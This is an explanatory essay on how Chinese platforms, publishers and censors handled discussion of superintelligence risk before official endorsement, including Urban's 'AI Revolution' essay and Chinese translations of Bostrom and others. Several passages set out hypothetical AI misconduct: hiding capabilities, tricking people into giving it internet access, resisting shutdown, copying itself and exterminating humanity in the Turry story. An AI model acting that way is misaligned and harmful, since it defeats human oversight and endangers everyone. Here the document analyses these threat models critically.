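# Chinese online discussion of superintelligence risk before official endorsement, 2014–2022

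## Superintelligence risk, Chinese platforms and the dates of official statements

Superintelligence, in Chinese 超级智能 or 超人工智能, means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Between 2014 and 2022, Chinese readers encountered the idea that such an AI might destroy or rule humanity. It appeared in a long translation on a question-and-answer site, in foreign books, in warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and in commentary on Go matches, scholars' quarrels and science fiction. Extreme risk means the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently escapes its control. Chinese media and executives called warnings about this risk 人工智能威胁论 ("AI threat theory"), often to dismiss them.

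Between 2014 and 2022, China's leaders did not speak of AI escaping human control. The period is therefore a good test of a common view, here called the cue-following hypothesis, that public discussion of a subject in China grows, or becomes safe, only after leaders have spoken of it. If the hypothesis holds for AI, people should have avoided discussing extreme risk, or stayed vague about it, until an official endorsement. An endorsement here is a statement by the top leadership or the central government that names loss of human control over AI as a danger; general language about safety is not enough. Open discussion before an endorsement would be evidence against the hypothesis, but the strength of that evidence depends on who could have stopped the discussion and what officials had already said.

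The argument for extreme risk begins with self-improvement. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would design better ones still. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form, added that a system can skilfully pursue almost any goal, including one its makers wrote down badly. Some steps help with nearly every goal. A system set to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers and none after being switched off, so it would have reason to gather computers, keep people from switching it off, and behave well until they no longer could. The result would be a machine that outthinks people, works towards something they do not want and leaves them no way to stop it. Critics doubt that each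 improvement would keep leading to another, since each gain may be harder to achieve than the last. They also doubt that anyone would give so much power to a system that had not earned trust in smaller jobs. Defenders answer that competition between companies and states would push people to hand over that power early.

This argument does not require the machine to be conscious. That is easy to miss in Chinese discussion because the usual term for AI with general, human-level ability is 强人工智能 ("strong AI"), which some writers take to imply consciousness. Readers who understand the term that way may mistakenly reject the argument because they think machines will never be conscious.

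### Where people talked

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site modelled on Quora that opened in 2011. It was invitation-only until 2013, and its early users tended to be students, programmers and other graduates in big cities. Readers vote answers up or down, long answers do well, and members can also publish essays in their own columns. No other large Chinese platform was better suited to texts that take an hour to read.

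WeChat, the messaging app that Tencent launched in 2011, had about a billion monthly accounts by 2018. Its public accounts (公众号) let a newspaper, a company or a single writer send articles to subscribers, who pass them on to friends and group chats. These accounts became important partly because of a crackdown on Weibo. Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (Cook et al., 2018) describes how the authorities acted against celebrity commentators on Weibo in 2013, after which large numbers of journalists and amateur writers set up "self-media" (自媒体), accounts that spread news to subscribers and sometimes earn money from advertising.

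The web portal Sina started Weibo, a microblog similar to Twitter, in 2009. Posts are short and public, film stars have the largest followings, and a list of trending searches shows users what others are reading. Weibo had about 400 million monthly users in 2018, more varied in age and education than Zhihu's. Remarks by famous foreigners spread fastest on Weibo, usually without the reasoning behind them.

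Bilibili began in 2009 as a video site for fans of Japanese animation and games. Viewers' comments scroll across the video as it plays, and newcomers had to pass a quiz before posting any. When the company listed in New York in 2018, it told investors that about four in five of its users were born between 1990 and 2009. The site hosted both film clips and home-made science explainers, so jokes about a robot uprising and serious accounts of one could reach the same audience.

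### Who could stop them

Chinese law holds companies responsible for what their users post. Since 2000, State Council rules have required internet firms to stop prohibited content from spreading, keep a record of it and report it, and the Cybersecurity Law repeated this duty in 2017. The prohibited categories are broad and include harm to "social order". A firm risks a fine or worse if it leaves prohibited content up, but only annoyed users if it deletes too much. Most removal is therefore platform self-censorship, in which a company deletes posts on its own judgement without an official having seen them.

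Pressure on Chinese platforms rose sharply in 2017. *Managing the Message*, a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, began investigating Weibo, Tencent and the search company Baidu in August over content on their platforms, and that the authorities fined all three in September. In the same two months, the regulator issued four sets of rules that shifted responsibility to individuals. Forums had to refuse users who would not register under their real names, comment services had to rate their users and blacklist serious offenders, holders of public accounts had to provide identity documents and a phone number, and people who ran group chats became answerable for what others wrote in them. Freedom House adds that from June 2017 even self-media needed a licence to carry news. An essay that stayed online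 in 2015 did so under looser controls than one from 2018, so their survival should not be given equal weight as evidence.

WeChat's server compares each message with a list of keyword combinations and drops any message that contains every part of one, without notifying the sender or receiver. Citizen Lab tested this by sending news articles to a group chat that contained one account registered to a mainland Chinese phone number and two registered abroad. When the mainland account failed to receive a text, the researchers trimmed it to the smallest set of words that still triggered the block. They found 241 blocked combinations before and during the Communist Party's congress of October 2017, including 37 that were neutral references to the Party's own policies and ideology. Citizen Lab could not determine whether the company was blocking more than required as a precaution or following a government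 plan.

The propaganda and internet authorities above the companies send editors and platforms secret censorship directives on what to delete, avoid or play down. Insiders leak some of these, and the website China Digital Times collects them. Freedom House analysed over 500 from 2013 to 2017, the great majority of which were instructions not to do something. In nearly a third of those from 2017, the authorities only wanted a story made less prominent, through "don't hype" orders, bans on special features, or instructions to move an item off the front page. Such articles stay online but reach fewer readers, so anyone who searches years later for deleted articles will miss this form of censorship.

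Leaked directives are a poor sample of those issued, and they became a worse one after 2014. Freedom House counted 341 leaked directives for 2013 and 2014 together, 81 for 2015, 95 for 2016 and 43 for 2017. Xiao Qiang, the founder of China Digital Times, thinks the authorities were issuing as many as before but sharing them had become more dangerous. The largest group in 2017, with 15 directives, concerned health and safety, including pollution, disasters and child abuse, and technology had no category of its own. The lack of a leaked order about a given AI essay is therefore weak evidence that no order existed, and weaker for 2017 than for 2014.

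A 2013 study by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts in the *American Political Science Review* gives better evidence about what censors look for. They collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which had been deleted. Across 85 subjects, about 13 per cent had been. Posts were much more likely to be deleted if they were part of a sudden burst of discussion about an event that might bring people together offline, such as a protest, whether they supported or opposed the government. Harsh criticism of officials and policies did not make deletion much more likely. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of themselves at high rates, whether or not there was such a burst.

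Comparing posts that people happened to write cannot rule out hidden differences between them, so the same three researchers ran an experiment, which they reported in *Science* in 2014. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites, submitted texts with randomly assigned content, and checked from computers around the world which ones appeared. To learn how censorship worked, they also set up a small social network in China and bought the standard censorship software for it, with customer support. As before, posts about events with potential for collective action were censored far more often than posts about other events, whether or not they criticised the government.

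Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky qualified this finding in the *Journal of Politics* in 2019. They argued that many of the tolerated criticisms in the 2013 data concerned policies on which the government was then asking for comments, and that tolerance looks narrower without them. WeChat's blocking of references to Party slogans does not fit the rule well either, although it came around a Party congress, one of the most sensitive times in Chinese politics.

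This disagreement matters little for extreme risk, though. An essay on how superintelligence might cause human extinction accuses no official and gives people no reason to protest. On King, Pan and Roberts's account, censors would have had little reason to delete it in 2015 or in 2022, so its survival is poor evidence of official approval. It does count against the stronger form of cue-following, in which people wait for an official signal before they speak at all. Discussion of AI taking jobs is closer to the kind of grievance that leads to protests, and posts on a few AI subjects were deleted.

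Chinese censors review books and films before release. A book sold in mainland China needs a book number, which only state-licensed publishing houses can obtain. Private firms find, translate and market many popular titles, but they must work through a licensed house, whose editors read the text and answer for it to the regulator. A feature film needs a permit from the film authority before cinemas can show it. Producers file an outline before shooting and later submit the finished cut. A foreign film must also be accepted by the state importer, which has brought in about 34 titles a year on revenue-sharing terms since 2012. In 2018 the Party's Central Propaganda Department took direct charge of both publishing and film. A licensed book about machine takeover therefore shows that at least one responsible person read it beforehand and judged it harmless, which a surviving Zhihu post does not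 show.

### What officials said, and when

Two words in the official texts mislead readers of English. The first, 安全, means both "safety" and "security". A contributor to the forum LessWrong complained in *China's Plan to Lead in AI* that translators of the government's 2017 AI plan had used "security" throughout one part of it without asking which meaning suited the context. The second, 可控 ("controllable"), does not always refer to keeping AI under human control. In the 2025 speech that appears below, Xi Jinping, China's top leader, also asked for AI hardware and software that are "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), a stock phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. A call for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI is therefore general safety language, and only an explicit reference to human control comes close to the worry about superintelligence.

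The general language starts with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, finished on 8 July 2017 and released on 20 July. In the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*, the cabinet listed the challenges as effects on employment, law, privacy and international relations, and told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It went further in one phrase, calling for China to study "robot alienation" as a problem common to all countries. In Marxist vocabulary, alienation happens when something people have made comes to dominate them as an alien power, so the phrase may well refer to machines turning on their makers, but the passage does not define it. In the plan's final section, on public opinion, the cabinet asked the media to make the healthy development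 of AI "a consensus in all of society", which also gave nervous editors a cue to favour optimism.

Xi held his first Politburo study session on AI on 31 October 2018. The Politburo is the Party's group of about 25 top officials, and at these sessions an expert lectures and the leader sets out the Party's position. According to the Xinhua report in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi spoke at length about growth and technological leadership, then asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", which he did not specify.

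Official wording about human control did appear in this period, but from below the top leadership. On 17 June 2019, within weeks of the Beijing AI Principles from a group of research institutes and companies, the state's expert committee on AI governance, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, published eight principles that asked only that AI be safe and controllable. The committee's next document went further. In the version published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives people the right to refuse an AI service, leave it, or shut the system down at any time, and requires that AI stay "always under human control". The science ministry published these norms, and Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Merics told the South China Morning Post that they were the government's first specification on AI ethics. They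 fall short of an official endorsement of concern about superintelligence, because an expert committee wrote them, they carry no penalties, and the sentence on control appears in a list of users' rights, not in a discussion of risks to humanity. The committee also advised people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. Still, the norms show that keeping AI under human control was an acceptable topic in China before the leaders took it up.

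China's leaders took up the subject in 2023, in two steps. On 28 April, the Politburo's quarterly statement on the economy asked officials to pay attention to developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. It also asked them to "take risk prevention into account", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, but again did not name the risks. The statement was notable because, according to Fynn Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the 2017 plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems.

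The second step came on 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to foreign guests at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In the full text, the government calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and says that the governance of AI bears on the future of humanity (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The text does not mention extinction, so readers have to infer the danger from the call for human control. It is still the earliest leadership statement that clearly meets the definition of an endorsement, and it came ten months after the period ended.

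The leaders did not repeat the phrase in every later statement. The Party's Central Committee adopted a long reform programme at its Third Plenum on 18 July 2024 and, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2024), released it three days later. In the relevant sentence, which Bit Wise gives in Chinese and English in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the Committee promises oversight systems for AI safety and also mentions cybersecurity. The analyst Matt Sheehan took it as the clearest sign until then that safety worries had reached the top leadership. In April 2025 Xi held a second Politburo study session on AI. He spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges", in the translation in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), but returned to the earlier wording, "safe, reliable and controllable". Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* note that the fullest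 public account of each session is a Xinhua report, so Xi may have said more than was published.

The human-control phrase is used mostly on occasions when foreigners are present. Xi used it on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an international event, but this time state television also made it prominent for Chinese viewers, as the headline of 央视新闻's *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), "Xi Jinping: Ensure that AI always remains under human control". He used it again on 24 September, when he met President Trump in Washington. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first meeting at which the two jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) carries the official wording. Two days later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI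 between the two governments and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Xi repeated the point when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump instead spoke against global rules for AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

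| Date | Who spoke, and where | Wording | Kind | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2017 | State Council, AI development plan | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | General safety | Creemers and colleagues |
| 31 October 2018 | Xi, Politburo study session | "secure, reliable, and controllable" | General safety | DigiChina |
| 17 June 2019 | State expert committee, governance principles | 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") | General safety, below leadership level | 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 |
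| 25 September 2021 | State expert committee, ethical norms | "always under human control" | Human control, below leadership level | CSET |
| 28 April 2023 | Politburo, quarterly economic meeting | "take risk prevention into account" | General safety; names general AI | South China Morning Post |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | "always remains under human control" | Human control | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
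| 18 July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | General safety | Bit Wise |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | General safety | CSET |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference, Shanghai | 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control") | Human control | 央视新闻 |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi, talks with Trump, Washington | "maintain human control over AI technologies" | Human control | Xinhua |
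| 26 September 2026 | China and the US, announcement of AI dialogue | "AI-related risks and benefits" | General safety | Xinhua |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, talks with Trump, Shenzhen | "AI always remains under human control" | Human control | Xinhua |

By the strict definition, everything Chinese writers and publishers did between 2014 and 2022 came before official endorsement. A defender of cue-following can still object that four of these official statements fall inside the period. After 20 July 2017, an author writing about dangerous AI could point to a State Council document that treated AI's risks as serious, and after September 2021 to one that explicitly mentioned human control. These statements may have given some protection to discussion in those years, but what the cabinet had asked of the media may equally have hindered it, and the two effects are hard to separate. The clearest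 tests of cue-following are therefore the cases from before July 2017: the Zhihu translation of 2015, the exchange between Musk, Gates and Chinese executives at Boao in the same year, and both of AlphaGo's famous matches, the second of which ended less than two months before the State Council's plan came out.

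## The Zhihu translation of "The AI Revolution", 2015

The first half of Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) appeared on 22 January 2015 on Wait But Why, his blog of long, humorous essays on big subjects, illustrated with stick figures. The second half followed within the month. Urban had no training in AI and wrote for people who had never thought about superintelligence. He said the post took him three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of an American business school, later listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans.

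In February a Zhihu member with the pen name Xie Xiongmao Jun (谢熊猫君, roughly "Mr Panda Xie") translated the essay into Chinese. The best account of its spread comes from an opponent, William Wang (2015), whose column *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") appeared in the June issue of the China Computer Federation's magazine. Wang reported that the translation was circulating on WeChat as 《人工智能达到奇点——最强论证文三部曲》, "AI Reaches the Singularity: the Strongest-Argued Trilogy". The singularity is the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Urban had written only two parts and guessed that superintelligence would arrive around 2060, so the new title overstated his essay.

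Wang wrote that the essay spread widely and startled many readers, especially ordinary people, but he gave no count of readers or shares. He was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, and his reply filled most of four pages of a learned society's magazine, which suggests that the essay had spread well beyond Zhihu.

### What Urban argued

Urban sorts AI into three levels. Artificial narrow intelligence does one thing, such as playing chess or planning a driving route, and was already widespread in 2015. The next two levels are artificial general intelligence, which Chinese writers call 强人工智能, and artificial superintelligence, which is 超人工智能 in the Chinese text that Wang quotes.

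In Part 2, on Wait But Why, Urban argues that speed is the smaller part of the difference between superintelligence and a human mind, although people tend to picture superintelligence as a human mind running very fast. A chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model, or even grasp that somebody built the skyscraper it was looking at. A machine slightly above people on the same scale would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees, and Urban thinks a self-improving machine would keep improving past that point.

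Urban begins his case that such a machine might come soon with the pace of history. In Part 1 of the essay, he imagines bringing a man from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill him. For the man from 1750 to do the same to someone else, he would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC, before cities and settled farming, because a visitor from 1500 would not be surprised enough. Urban calls the amount of change that would kill the visitor a Die Progress Unit, and he argues that each unit has taken far less time than the one before. He follows the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

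"The AI Revolution" then turns from history to AI that improves itself. The blog kottke.org reprinted the passage in February 2015 under the title *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. It illustrates I. J. Good's 1965 argument with a program that starts out about as intelligent as a village idiot and improves itself to Einstein's level, after which further improvement is easier.

Urban based his dates on a 2013 survey in which the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The experts also gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of that machine and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Urban guessed that they would have given it an even chance within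 about twenty years, added this to 2040 and got 2060. He presents this date as the median opinion of the field, although it rests on his own interpolation between two answers. The average expert gave a 52 per cent chance that the outcome would be good or extremely good for humanity and a 31 per cent chance that it would be bad or extremely bad.

These numbers are less reliable than they appear in the essay. Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to 549 people and got 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from participants in conferences on general AI, who had presumably chosen the subject because they thought it promising. Urban also cites a survey by the author James Barrat, which has the same weakness because Barrat asked people at such a conference. Only 2 per cent of them answered that general AI would never come.

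The essay then tells the story that people remember, about Robotica, an imaginary start-up of fifteen people that builds Turry, a machine that handwrites marketing notes. Turry practises one sentence, "We love our customers", photographs each attempt, compares it with thousands of samples and is told whether it is good or bad. Its programmed goal is to write and test as many notes as it can and to keep improving. The engineers have given it some ability to improve its own code, and it speeds up. One day it asks for more examples of casual English. The easy way to supply them is to connect it to the internet, which company rules forbid for any self-learning system. But competitors are close behind and the machine seems far below human level, so the engineers connect it for an hour.

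A month later, everyone on Earth chokes to death within a day. Turry and its newly built assembling machines then turn the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of Turry, and stack the finished notes a mile high.

Urban spends the rest of the essay explaining that Turry neither malfunctioned nor changed its goal. Nearly all of this part comes from Bostrom's book, including the point that a system does not outgrow a silly goal by becoming more intelligent. People might switch Turry off or rewrite its goal, and either would mean fewer good notes. They are also made of atoms that Turry could use. So Turry hid how capable it had become and chose the request that would get it online. During its hour online, it copied itself to other computers and tricked strangers into helping to build the microscopic robots that later released the gas. Urban compares the killing, which involved no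 hatred, to a person cutting hair or making a salad.

Urban also says that whether a machine is conscious matters little to the danger, and that a machine turning evil is something from films. The translation could correct the misunderstanding of Chinese readers who took 强人工智能 to imply consciousness.

The story's speed and technology are its weak points. Turry goes from handwriting to outwitting the human race within weeks, in one small company, without anyone noticing, and it masters atom-by-atom manufacturing, a technology nobody has. Urban defends the speed, and Bostrom thought a rapid rise was the most likely kind once a machine reaches human level. But the experts in the survey Urban cites thought a jump within two years unlikely, and a slower rise would give engineers many more chances to catch the machine hiding something. The general argument for extreme risk does not depend on nanotechnology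 or on everything happening within a month.

### William Wang's rebuttal

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, recommended the essay in June 2015, with Guan (2015), in *Wait But Why*, calling it "a perfect primer for the layperson". That month, Wang told Chinese computer scientists that the essay's foundation was junk science.

Wang began by noting that the author was a politics graduate writing on what Wang called a commercial promotional blog. He objected to hand-drawn charts without sources or real data, and to frightening terms such as "time travel" and "super AI". He then asked whether singularity theory is a scientific theory. The US National Academy of Sciences defines a theory as a well-supported explanation that draws together facts, laws and tested hypotheses. Wang wrote that singularity theory offers no mathematical statement or proof, nothing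 to measure and no experiment that others could repeat. He traced it to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that people would be able to build superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would then end. Wang said Kurzweil reworked this into a forecast that people would merge with machines in 2045 and live for ever.

The longest part of the column is about Kurzweil. Wang searched the archive of the leading AI association and found no papers by him. Wang credited speech recognition to Bell Labs, Raj Reddy, IBM's Fred Jelinek and others, and mocked Kurzweil for taking 250 pills a day and selling longevity supplements. He also repeated eight complaints from a 2010 American article about how Kurzweil sells his ideas, including that he plays on fear and once cited a research report that did not exist.

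Finally Wang asked whether AI had advanced far enough for people to fear for their safety, and answered 完全没必要担心, "there is absolutely no need to worry". He wrote that speech recognition made very many mistakes with old people, children and strong regional accents. Translation from Chinese into English was poor, which he illustrated with a picture of an automatic translation that read "translation server error", and he predicted similar errors for the next ten years. Deep learning had improved the classification of sounds, images and text but had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. He quoted his teacher's colleague Eduard Hovy, who asked what "buy" means to a computer in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car". He ended with a joke from Justine Cassell, a professor who studies conversational machines, that people shouldn't be afraid because the robots' batteries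 would be flat in twenty minutes.

### What the rebuttal hits

Wang's best point is about theory, and it weakens Part 1. Nobody can measure a Die Progress Unit, and the law of accelerating returns does not predict when a particular machine will exist. Urban partly concedes this about some of his drawings. In a note to the staircase on which he ranks ants, chimpanzees and people, he admits that the positions are not based on scientific data. Readers who believed that superintelligence was near because history is speeding up had good reason to reconsider after reading Wang.

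The charge that the essay lacked sources is much less fair. Urban named the surveys behind his dates, and experts' expectations were also public elsewhere. A month before he published, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, probably part of the same research. The survey found that they strongly expected human-level machines within the century but thought it very hard to say when. The essay would have been better with more of that uncertainty. Still, it had data, and Wang could have criticized the sample or the invented 2060 date instead of telling readers there was none.

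Some of Wang's complaints suggest hurried reading. The only time travel in the essay is the trip from 1750, which is an illustration. Wang presents a sentence about an all-powerful god arriving on Earth, and whether it will be kind, as the essay's conclusion, but that sentence closes Part 1 and introduces the question Part 2 discusses. He does not mention Bostrom or the handwriting machine in the column.

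Because of that omission, the attack on Kurzweil fails as an answer to the essay. Urban presents Kurzweil as an optimist and reports that critics mock him. He guesses that three experts think Kurzweil badly wrong for every one who agrees, and complains that only about 20 of the more than 700 pages in Kurzweil's best-known book cover the dangers. The argument that AI could cause extinction comes from Bostrom and does not depend on Kurzweil. Wang may well be right about the pills, but he went too far in claiming that nobody in industry had heard of any contribution by Kurzweil, whom Google had hired in 2012 to work on language understanding.

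Wang knew far more than Urban about the state of the technology, and his description was accurate for 2015. It counts strongly against the story of a handwriting machine that becomes a strategist in weeks. It counts less against the general warning, because Wang looked ten years ahead and the median date given by the essay's experts was 2040. A 2015 program's failure to understand "buy" is no evidence about a program built twenty-five years later, and deep learning has since moved well into reasoning and planning. Urban had already addressed the point about flat batteries when he discussed the suggestion that people could just pull the plug. He replied that by the time anybody thought of it, a superintelligence would have copied itself elsewhere or arranged another power supply.

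Better answers had appeared in Chinese three months earlier. Erik Sherman (2015), in *放一百个心,机器人不会反攻人类* ("Rest Assured, Robots Won't Turn on Humanity"), collected scientists' replies to Hawking and Gates for the Chinese site of *Fortune* magazine. Deborah Johnson, who taught ethics to engineers at the University of Virginia, argued that machines act on their own only within limits that designers set, and that people decide when a machine is reliable enough for a task. Her argument does address the Turry story, since it denies that anyone would hand so much over to a machine so early. Urban would reply that the engineers at Robotica did decide, under pressure from competitors and with a false idea of what the machine could do.

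Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research appears in both texts. Sherman quotes him as saying that loss of control was unlikely because people would be very proactive about how they used AI. Wang praised the hundred-year study of AI that Horvitz had started at Stanford, then told his readers not to worry at all. Horvitz's reassurance differed from Wang's because it depended on some people worrying early enough.

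### Nobody asked for its removal

Wang wanted readers to stop believing the essay, but he did not ask Zhihu or WeChat to take it down or hint that the subject was unsuitable for the public. He wrote that, as a specialist, he thought it necessary to clear up some questions. He mentioned no Chinese leader, law or policy, and all twelve of his references are in English. If he had considered talk of human extinction politically risky, a column in a national society's magazine would have been a natural place to say so, or he might have avoided the subject.

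Zhihu or Tencent could have deleted the translation, and the internet authorities could have ordered them to, but neither Wang nor later readers mention any attempt to remove it. Leaving it up was a small concession, because a story about an American start-up and its stationery gives people nothing to protest about. The English original comes closest to politics in a passing scenario in which ISIS, Iran or North Korea builds the first superintelligence. Still, the translator, the people who shared the text and the magazine that attacked it all acted more than two years before the State Council published its AI plan, and they had no official line on machines escaping control to follow.

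The essay resurfaced a year later, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A poster on V2EX, a forum popular with Chinese programmers, recommended it again. They had read it a year earlier and again after AlphaGo's win, and were "scared to death" both times. The post credits 谢熊猫君 and links to the translation on Zhihu, both as an answer and as an essay in the translator's own column. It also reproduces Urban's long list of sources, with Bostrom's book at the top. The Zhihu version probably carried this list too, in which case Chinese readers could see where the claims came from, whatever the copies on WeChat had cut.

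By then some scientists had moved closer to the frightened poster than to Wang. In 2016 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*), a journal of the state-backed China Association for Science and Technology, printed an essay titled 奇点降临, "The Singularity Arrives". Its author agreed that people had hyped the singularity for years and that most scientists thought it remote. But the author defined the singularity as the moment when a program can produce a stronger program, and argued that deep learning had nearly reached or already passed that point. That claim was too strong, because AlphaGo improved by adjusting the weights inside networks its engineers had designed and did not design a successor.

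## Chinese editions of Western books on AI risk

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the first source listed under Urban's essay. CITIC Press, a Beijing publisher that belongs to a state-owned conglomerate, released a Chinese edition, 《超级智能》, in 2015. Licensed publishers vet what they print, so a published translation is better evidence of official tolerance than an online post that nobody deleted.

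Chinese publishers had already issued two books on the subject, and they went on to issue many more.

| Book | Chinese title | Publisher and year |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo de Garis, *The Artilect War* | 智能简史 ("A Brief History of Intelligence") | Tsinghua University Press, 2007 |
| Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* | 奇点临近 | China Machine Press, 2011 |
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 超级智能 | CITIC Press, 2015 |
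| Murray Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* | 技术奇点 | CITIC Press, 2016 |
| James Barrat, *Our Final Invention* | 我们最后的发明 | Publishing House of Electronics Industry, 2016 |
| Yuval Noah Harari, *Homo Deus* | 未来简史 ("A Brief History of the Future") | CITIC Press, 2017 |
| Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* | 生命3.0 | Zhejiang Education Publishing House, 2018 |
| Yuval Noah Harari, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* | 今日简史 ("A Brief History of Today") | CITIC Press, 2018 |
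| Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* | AI新生 ("AI Reborn") | CITIC Press, 2020 |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* | 危崖 | CITIC Press, 2021 |

CITIC published six of the ten books, so the list reflects the judgement of only five publishers. But CITIC is state-owned and kept publishing on the subject for six years, so its first book presumably caused it no serious trouble.

### De Garis and Yudkowsky

Hugo de Garis, a British-Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, worked at Chinese universities in the late 2000s, first in Wuhan and then in Xiamen. He calls godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He expects people to divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects whatever the danger, and Terrans, who would rather fight than let anyone risk human extinction. He thinks a war between them, fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions.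 People would do the killing before any machine had turned on them, but the Terrans would be fighting because they feared what the machines would do. A state university's press printed this argument about extinction through AI in 2007. De Garis's Chinese post may have made him easier to accept than an outsider with the same views.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2006 paper on AI and global risk reached Chinese readers without a publisher. The translation, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky, an American writer, co-founded as the Singularity Institute and which took its current name in 2013. The translation names no translator and renders Bostrom's surname in two ways, so it probably had no professional editor.

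Yudkowsky's best-known warning in it is against assuming that a machine will do something because it could. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city and concludes that the future will be full of cheesecake, without asking whether the machine would have any motive to bake one. Yudkowsky raises the same objection to the assumptions that a powerful AI must destroy humanity or that it must cure disease. He thinks the outcome depends on which goals its makers manage to give it.

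Yudkowsky explains why a machine might improve suddenly by comparing it to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Each fission set off *k* others on average. The reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Fermi's team reached 1.0006. Neutrons went through about 1,200 generations in two minutes, so the reaction doubled in that time (1.0006^1200 ≈ 2). At 0.9994 it would have halved. The physicists had added uranium and graphite gradually, yet the reactor went from a reaction that died away to one that grew in an afternoon. Yudkowsky expects something similar from an AI that rewrites itself, once each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement. The comparison makes a sudden jump after years of steady work easier to believe, but it gives no reason why the ratio should stay above 1 once the machine has used up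 the easy improvements.

The Chinese version keeps in full a passage that would have stopped any licensed publisher. In it, Yudkowsky uses communism as his example of a philosophical failure, because intelligent and honest people promoted it in the nineteenth century, expected it to make workers happier and richer, and were wrong. He warns programmers against building any favourite political system into an AI, because they would be fixing a means instead of describing the end. Nobody in China had to approve a file on an American website, so the passage's survival is not evidence of official tolerance, but it is a useful example of a translation that no censor or cautious editor changed.

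### Bostrom's argument and its Chinese readers

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford, begins by comparing people with gorillas. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, because people have cleverer brains. People would depend on a superintelligence in the same way, but they have one advantage, which is that they make the first move.

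How much time they would have depends on how fast the system's intelligence, *I*, grows. Bostrom writes that this rate equals the effort spent on improving the system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard further improvement is: d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. While human engineers supply the effort, *O* rises slowly. At a point he calls the crossover, the system begins to do most of the work on itself, and *O* rises with *I*. If *O* = *cI* and *R* stays constant, growth becomes exponential. If improvement gets harder in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If it gets easier, growth is faster than exponential. Bostrom thinks *R* may well be low at the crossover, because a program that already works could quickly get better by running on more computers or reading the whole internet. Nobody has measured *R* for such a system, and the dispute over whether intelligence would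 rise suddenly is largely about how high *R* would be.

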